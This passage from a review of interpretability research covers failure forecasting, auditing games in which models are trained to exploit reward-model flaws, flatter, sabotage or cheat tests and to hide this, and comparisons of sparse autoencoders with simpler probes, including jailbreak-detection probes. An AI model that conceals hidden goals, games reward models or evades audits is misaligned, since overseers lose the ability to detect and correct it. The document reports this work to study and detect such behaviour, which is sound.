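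|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

The ranking is better than chance in all three models, and a tester who can ask only a few hundred questions would find more failures by using it. It is too weak for a user to rely on when deciding whether to trust a particular answer. In OLMo and Qwen, it was also somewhat unreliable within its top tenth, where a tester would start.

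Activations cluster by type of question, so the raw angle between two of them mostly reflects their clusters. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract each cluster's average first, and the result depends on this step. Without it, the correlation for single questions in Llama became +0.178, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. The forecasts also aren't entirely independent of the combined questions, because the team used a tenth of the examples to choose which layer to read.

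A second experiment treats a question in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. The team ranked facts by comparing the activation for each English question, such as one about the capital of Spain, with the main directions of variation in text in the other language, such as Dutch. Developers could use this ranking to translate and test only the riskiest facts. In Llama-3.2-3B, it beat chance in all ten languages, with the largest gain in Dutch (0.419, against 0.219 for chance). In two other models, it beat chance in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, perhaps because Qwen learned many facts directly in Chinese and doesn't rely on combining them with an English representation.

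Forecasts for whole topics were less reliable. Across types of two-step questions, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.61 in Llama, but it was weaker and not statistically significant in OLMo and Qwen. Across 20 topics per language, it was significant in five of the ten languages. Averaging had helped a lot with the groups of questions, but those groups were sorted by interference, while a topic mixes questions with high and low interference.

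### Catching errors one image at a time

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) scores individual inputs to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same activation space and classifies an image by finding the closest label. Its detector predicts whether CLIP's label is wrong and, if so, whether the cause is ordinary confusion, a corrupted image or a deliberate attack.

The detector splits CLIP's activations for an image into 49,152 sparse autoencoder directions, keeps the 300 strongest, and passes them to a small network that predicts whether CLIP will fail on the image. In training, the autoencoder first learns to reconstruct activations. The small network then learns from images on which CLIP succeeded or failed. Finally, the two train together to make the directions more useful for recognizing failures.

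| What the detector used | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on CIFAR-100 | AUROC on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations without an autoencoder | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| Autoencoder without the joint training | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| SuperMentor, the best earlier method tested | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| The full FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

FailSAE beats the earlier methods only after the joint training. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations did clearly worse than SuperMentor, so much of the improvement comes from labeled failures rather than from features the autoencoder found by itself. The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, CLIP's own confidence in its chosen label.

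Even the full detector would be hard to use for accepting or rejecting predictions automatically. On ImageNet, with a cutoff that let it classify 95% of one group correctly (successes or failures), it misclassified 64.6% of the other.

Ma and colleagues also compared the directions active when CLIP succeeded with those active when it failed. Of the 1,000 directions most often active on correctly classified images, 703 were specific to a class, compared with 586 for ordinary errors. CLIP seems to detect less of what defines the object, and more of its general style, on images it gets wrong. This could help a developer understand a failure, but the labels are incomplete. People found a clear class concept in only about a quarter of the most strongly active directions they inspected.

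FailSAE's forecasts have almost no lead time, because CLIP must process the image before the detector can score it. The test failures also came from the same kinds of corruption and attack as the training failures, so the detector may miss failures caused by other kinds, such as fog if it was trained only on blur.

### Stopping a robot in time

Predicting errors is especially important for robots, which can break something before anyone reacts. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for signs of failure inside π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They recorded its activations and attention while it attempted a standard set of simulated tasks. The strongest sign was how confidently a probe could read the direction of the robot's next movement from the activations. Attention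 patterns also helped, while probes for the state of the gripper were less useful.

The baselines were the distance from the average successful attempt and probes trained on random labels. The random-label probes test whether any probe's confidence would work, regardless of its training labels. The real movement labels mattered, which suggests that the signal is related to how the model plans its movements. However, the measurements summarize whole attempts, so they don't establish how early a robot could have stopped.

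A robot also needs a cutoff for the warning score that doesn't interrupt it constantly. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to limit the rate of false alarms. The simplest version records the highest warning score from each of a set of successful attempts. With 99 such attempts and a limit of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th-lowest of those scores. The highest score from a new successful attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the cutoff.

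The method needs no examples of failure, which is useful when failures are dangerous or expensive to collect. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor could miss every failure and still satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that new attempts resemble the old ones. In an unfamiliar kitchen, successful attempts might set off the alarm far more than 5% of the time.

### A standard for forecasts

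*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a claim about a model's internals should meet three conditions before it is used to evaluate the model. The claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on different kinds of input; and predictive, meaning that it states in advance what the model will do under specified conditions. In the paper's assessment, none of four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three.

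One example is a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that is active for "doctor" and causes masculine endings could represent either the profession or the gender. The model is biased if the neuron represents the profession, but not if it represents the gender. The training data can't show which it represents, but a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could, because the neuron should be active there only if it represents gender.

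They add that researchers who forecast from geometry have to commit to a specific quantity, such as an angle or a number of dimensions. Isabelle Lee co-wrote both this paper and the interference study, which does commit to one quantity.

Chou and colleagues' rule is clearly falsifiable, since it predicts which network in a comparison will transfer better and was wrong in 34 of 126 comparisons. It is only partly reproducible, because it held across many convolutional networks but not in the largest transformers. It predicts how well a network transfers to new classes in general, but not how the network will handle any particular image. The overspecialization explanation is less secure than the rule, because something else could cause both compressed clouds and poor transfer.

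The interference score is also falsifiable, and its sign was the same in all three language models. But no one has tested whether interference causes the errors in those models. A direct test would be to push two overlapping representations apart and check whether the model then answers correctly.

FailSAE's score and its explanation should be judged separately. The score was stable across three training runs and beat the earlier methods on all three datasets. The explanation depends on the autoencoder's directions, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Two detectors could therefore flag the same images but produce different explanations.

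None of these studies published its forecasts before the outcomes could be known. Lu and colleagues could do this fairly easily, since their score doesn't require running the model on the combined question. They could fix the layer and the cutoff, publish a ranking of untried combinations, and let someone else run the model.

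## Audits of models with a deliberately planted flaw

An auditor who searches a new model for hidden goals doesn't know what those goals might be, or whether the model has any, so finding nothing proves little. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a particular flaw, and other people, who don't know what the flaw is, try to find it. Because the first group knows the flaw, it can count how often each method finds it. Researchers call models built for this purpose model organisms.

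An auditor who detects a planted flaw and also understands it may be able to predict behavior that nobody has seen yet.

### A model that plays to its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of exploiting the mistakes of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

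The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional study attributed to the University of Oxford. The study listed 52 preferences of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Concealment fit the objective of scoring well, because the fictional reward models gave very low scores to answers that acknowledged flaws in this kind of training.

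Preferences held out of training help show whether such a model has learned a general objective or just a list of habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B with preference tuning. The training made the model act more often on the held-out preferences as well as the trained ones. Someone who had worked out the objective and read the documents could have predicted this.

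Four teams investigated the original model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

One technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's answer. Training had taught the assistant not to reveal its hidden objective, but the simulated user's messages revealed something about the preferences in only 1.2% of samples. Having the model continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behavior worked in 11.4%. Neither technique worked on the Llama version. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features connected with the hidden objective. These features were active even on harmless questions.

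The game doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because each winning team had both the weights and the data, and the losing team had neither.

### Reading the model or searching its data

AI agents can play the same auditing game many times, with different tools, without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Both interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too optimistic.

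Agents could win with an SAE trained on the data used for the model organism, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fake study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, worry that SAEs may therefore be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. That could still help a developer, who has the data, but it wouldn't help find a flaw that no document describes.

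The Llama replication offers some contrary evidence. An SAE trained without the synthetic documents had a feature that was active whenever the model acted on several quite different preferences, including recommending movies and encouraging people to vote. In the original Llama, however, this feature responded mainly to technical topics such as chemistry, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual label. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test whether finding the feature would have helped anyone win.

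### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, so nobody has to label its output, as they do with an SAE. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
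- The activation reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and estimates h.

Training minimizes the average squared error of the round trip:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The verbalizer never sees the text that produced h, and the reconstructor sees only the explanation. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

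where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (5, 2) and (1, 3). Their average is (3, 2.5), and each is at a squared distance of 4.25 from it. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 1.7, the FVE is 1 − 1.7/4.25 = 0.6.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with a warm-up on summaries. They cut off texts at random points, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, and record the activation at the last token. They then train the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

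Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries. The verbalizer writes its own explanations and earns a reward of

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

so training favors explanations from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary gradient descent. A penalty for straying too far from the warmed-up verbalizer helps keep the text readable. By the end, the FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

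The warm-up also affects how people read the results. Its prompt had Opus describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text, so the explanations sound like reports of thoughts from the start, whether or not they are accurate.

### Whether the explanations are true

An explanation can be false and still give a low reconstruction error. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a low error shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them. Early evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time,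 yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim even though the claim is false.

Training could also have produced a private code between the two parts. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

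They tested whether explanations relate to behavior by editing one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and normally ended the second line with "rabbit." The explanation for the line break, before the second line began, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse," "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese," ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model at the line break with the difference:

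Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

This changed the rhyme about half the time, to "mouse" and "house" about equally often. Some of the other completions were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding the idea of a mouse might make the word "mouse" more likely without showing that the model had planned a rhyme. A second edit avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did. The setup was fragile, and the original behavior didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

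Explanations often invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Most false claims were still related to the text, and claims about its theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighboring tokens, so the researchers trusted repeated themes more. They could check only claims about the text, because nobody can directly check a claim about the model's reasoning.

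Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims in an NLA's explanations of a small Qwen model. For the last 50 steps of training, they had a second model judge the explanations, and they added reward for true claims and subtracted it for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague.

They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. After the first 100 steps, its explanations became less likely to reveal when a book was written or how the model had solved a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. This supports the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw.

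Another of their tests is closer to forecasting. The model answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the explanation whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Scores didn't improve after the first 100 steps, and better NLA designs didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. If so, a better verbalizer won't help with that kind of forecast.

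### The auditing game with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploits reward models. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the fake study, and gave them to an auditing agent in various combinations with chat and a search engine for the training data. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model's odd habits came from what it had learned about flaws in reward models, not just list the habits.

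Agents with an NLA could succeed at the audit without access to the training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found an NLA explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help in any combination.

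Searching the data was still a strong baseline. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the fake study almost immediately, and an NLA gave no further benefit. They did worse when they could search all the data, because they assumed the flaw came from a later stage of training and looked there first. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

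The success without training data is impressive, but the NLA had two advantages. First, it started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights contained what that model had learned from the fake documents. Some explanations named the Oxford study, but that detail could have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activation. Second, the researchers knew from earlier work which layer contained a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the reward models behind them. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose.

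### Activation oracles

An NLA's user can't choose what the explanation covers. An activation oracle, by contrast, is a language model trained to answer specific questions about activations, such as what word another model is hiding. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted activations v into the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

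The oracle learned from about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. These activations all came from ordinary models, but the oracle also worked on models that had been fine-tuned further.

One test used 20 models whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, it identified hidden instructions in 59% of cases, against 52%. It matched or beat the best prompt-only method on two of three kinds of secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) later used an NLA to describe how such word-hiding models differ from their originals, and recovered the secret word for most of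 them.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can seem to read a model's internal state when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text and answered from that. This can't fully explain the secret-word results, because the word wasn't in the prompt. But an oracle's question can also suggest an answer, a problem that NLAs avoid because they aren't given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles produced confident but invented explanations.

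### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help an agent carry out a whole investigation. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behavior, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from synthetic documents that described it. Within each pair, they used a different method to train each model not to confess.

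An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
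| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only prompts, and a helper model writes many varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper, the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

The five tools that use activations, including SAEs and activation oracles, helped mainly on models that had been trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

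A tool that finds good evidence by itself therefore doesn't necessarily help an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- Agents don't use the tool. When they could have the model continue plain text, they never tried it in two-thirds of the runs.
- The tool distracts them. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.
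- They don't draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for programming problems and their inputs and outputs, but the agents went on to ask generic coding questions.

In other cases the evidence was enough. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone, eight using an SAE and 14 using an activation oracle. Better agents may narrow the gap, since much of it comes from how agents use the tools.

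Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and an agent that makes ten guesses isn't penalized if nine are wrong, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test that included clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. But the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did.

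### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

All these results depend on planted flaws being about as hard to find as natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give strong evidence that many planted flaws are easier. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

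δ_j = average of (h_j, fine-tuned − h_j, original)

Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, δ often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens closest in meaning to δ included "culinary," and steering with δ produced text about cakes.

The researchers gave these results to an agent and tested it on 33 model organisms, including some with emergent misalignment. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

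Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

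Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and the effect was clear with one ordinary document for every ten about the planted facts. With equal amounts, the agents on average identified no more than the general subject. But mixing also weakened the models' belief in the planted facts, especially in a small Llama model, so a weaker flaw may explain part of the drop.

The objection could also apply to methods that only use prompts. In *AuditBench*, having the model continue plain text worked best on models whose flaw was planted by training on documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because the models reproduced something like those documents. A model whose flaw arose naturally may have no such documents to reproduce.

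### Tests with more realistic training

Karvonen and colleagues anticipated this objection by making ordinary chat 90% of the training data for their word-hiding models. The activation oracle still did better than earlier methods, though it named the hidden word only about a fifth of the time. This is some evidence that the oracle doesn't rely only on the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With that frequency controlled, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially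 in two and stayed about the same in four.

Other changes had larger effects. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when models learned them during the original preference tuning, among ordinary examples, instead of in extra training afterward. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them from another quirky model's answers. Activation oracles were right about these models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a model's answers are more natural than purpose-written training data and so leave less of a stylistic trace.

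Careless training can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models from the same collection with the logit lens, which translates an activation into likely next tokens. The method worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities, and its success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. In another collection, the original training had damaged the models' ability to chat, and retraining them by preference tuning largely repaired it. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most. A failed audit of a damaged model may therefore understate how well the method works.

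Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against routinely mixing in chat data, contrary to the advice of Minder and colleagues. They recommend preference tuning, followed by averaging the flawed model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_flawed

A smaller q preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behavior, so the researcher has to find a value that keeps both.

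In tests by Szablewski and colleagues, a method's score on one model organism poorly predicted its score on another with the same quirk. Methods generally worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Developers usually have such a version if a flaw arises during fine-tuning, but if it forms gradually during pretraining, there may be no earlier model that is both free of the flaw and capable enough to compare. The tests used models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so they can't show how hard it is to find deception in a large model.

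## Interpretability methods compared with simple baselines

In the AuditBench experiments, the tools that helped an auditor most only prompted the model, without reading its activations. Researchers outside auditing have run similar comparisons, mostly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes far more data and computation to train than a linear probe, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the SAE's dictionary against. One way to judge an SAE is to test whether it does a practical task better than a method that needs less data and computation.

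### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on probing tasks. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran Google's Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token.

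An SAE probe takes dictionary entries as input instead of the raw activation. The team compared each entry's average strength on positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 entries with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They expected this to help most when the training data were poor. An ordinary probe can easily learn chance patterns in a small dataset, and a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to.

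Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes beat a baseline by luck. To avoid this, the team imitated a practitioner who trains a "quiver" of several kinds of probe, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only then measures it on test data. The quiver first held five baselines, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network. The team then added SAE probes and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUROC measures how much SAEs help that practitioner. It can be negative, because a probe that does well on the validation data by chance can be chosen over a better one.

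With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

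SAE probes gave no consistent gain in any of these conditions. In the last two, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average.

The result also depended on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. Probes that used each entry's maximum over all the tokens beat it on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% after the team built a baseline that could also use all the tokens.

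SAEs did better at finding faults in the data. One SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and most of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. Logistic regression could reveal the same errors, but the single latent was right more often on mislabeled sentences, presumably because the SAE had learned it without labels.

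### Harmful requests in new disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to safety work, training probes to detect harmful user requests even when a jailbreak disguised them. The training data included four jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful.

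A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. It did about as well when it read only the marker that ends the user's turn, so it could raise an alarm before the model began its response. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

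The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC about 0.002 lower on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on the new data, than a probe trained on the original activations. After this and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. However, the comparison slightly favored the linear probe because the team had used SAEs to clean the data. Through an SAE entry for question marks, they had found that only the harmless requests contained questions, which a probe could have used as a shortcut.

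Samuel Marks, who had led Anthropic's auditing game, replied that such experiments test whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which is a hypothesis about classifiers rather than SAEs. It could be false even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into human concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would have a person read what the SAE's entries represent and choose which ones the probe may use. The DeepMind team answered that SAEs should be useful for concepts people care about, and that a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right ones.

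Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something like this fairer test, with a language model instead of a person. The model ranked eight entries by relevance, and they dropped the ones it labeled spurious. On two datasets, this raised the AUROC on changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than changing the texts had lowered it.

Another commenter in the exchange with Marks noted that a model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the benchmark's labels. A probe trained on the labels will then match the benchmark better than the model's own concept does, but the model's concept may better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse, which neither team's experiment did.

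### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by summing about 20 of them. The setup favored the SAEs, since each had room for exactly 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active entries.

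In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered three out of 3,200 and still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

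An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features, partly because common features dominate the average error. In the realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The most common tenth of the features accounted for about 63% of all appearances, so an SAE can leave out most of the others with little increase in average error. If a dangerous behavior depends on a rare feature, the SAE will probably leave that feature out.

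Different dictionaries can also produce the same activation. Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) always appear together. A dictionary with the single direction (1, 1) rebuilds their sum exactly with one entry, whereas the true features need two. SAE training penalizes extra entries, so it favors the single direction over the two true features. Korznikov's features were independent, but a dictionary of 3,200 directions still contains more than 10⁵¹ different sets of 20, many of which can come fairly close to the same activation.

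Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same disconnect with 16,384 artificial features, some of which tended to occur together or depended on others. The SAE design with the best reconstruction was poor at recovering features, and Matryoshka, the best at recovering them, reconstructed activations poorly. The best SAE detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.974 for logistic regression trained on the true labels. All the features were directions by construction, so the SAEs' errors can't be due to a failure of the linear representation hypothesis. When Korznikov and colleagues ran this benchmark with their own settings, Matryoshka came last of four designs, so a design's ranking depends heavily on the training settings.

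### Random dictionaries

For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random versions. One version fixed the dictionary directions at random values. Another let them move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder directions, which largely determine when each entry is active.

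| Version of a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one entry | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score measures whether swapping entries can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. The researchers also had a language model label the entries and predict from each label when the entry would be active. This worked almost as well for the dictionary kept near its random start (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90).

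Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches on every measure, since the scores of 0.69 and 0.73 come from different versions. In tests on two models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training also still shapes the version kept near its random start. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of 0.6 set by training, so it can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance.

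On probing, the fully random dictionary kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

Some of the standard tests are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in the SAEBench suite. On one, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. Another ranked a perfect dictionary of artificial features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The most reliable test was based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. On the older probing test, which Korznikov and colleagues used, the difference between two single runs had to be about 0.035 to be meaningful. The gap between the trained and random dictionaries was 0.03, although this was an average over three runs.

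Other studies have found tasks where trained dictionaries clearly outperform random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a test on the circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence with two names. Random dictionaries were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling this circuit with a few entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE entries to match related items in areas such as formal mathematics and computer code. The trained SAE significantly outperformed a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. The success criterion, written down before the test, was 12 of 16.

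SAEs trained on numerical summaries of satellite images beat a random dictionary at reconstructing the summaries, but not at isolating concepts. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) found that 88% of the dictionary entries for one set of summaries matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, while the original numbers typically matched 12. Entries from a random dictionary were just as selective, so the selectivity came from sparsity and not from what the SAE had learned. Only the trained dictionary reconstructed the summaries accurately, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random one.

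### Absorbed, silent and unstable features

A dictionary that beats a random one can still mislead its readers through feature absorption. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a case where an entry seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, in which a different entry is active instead.

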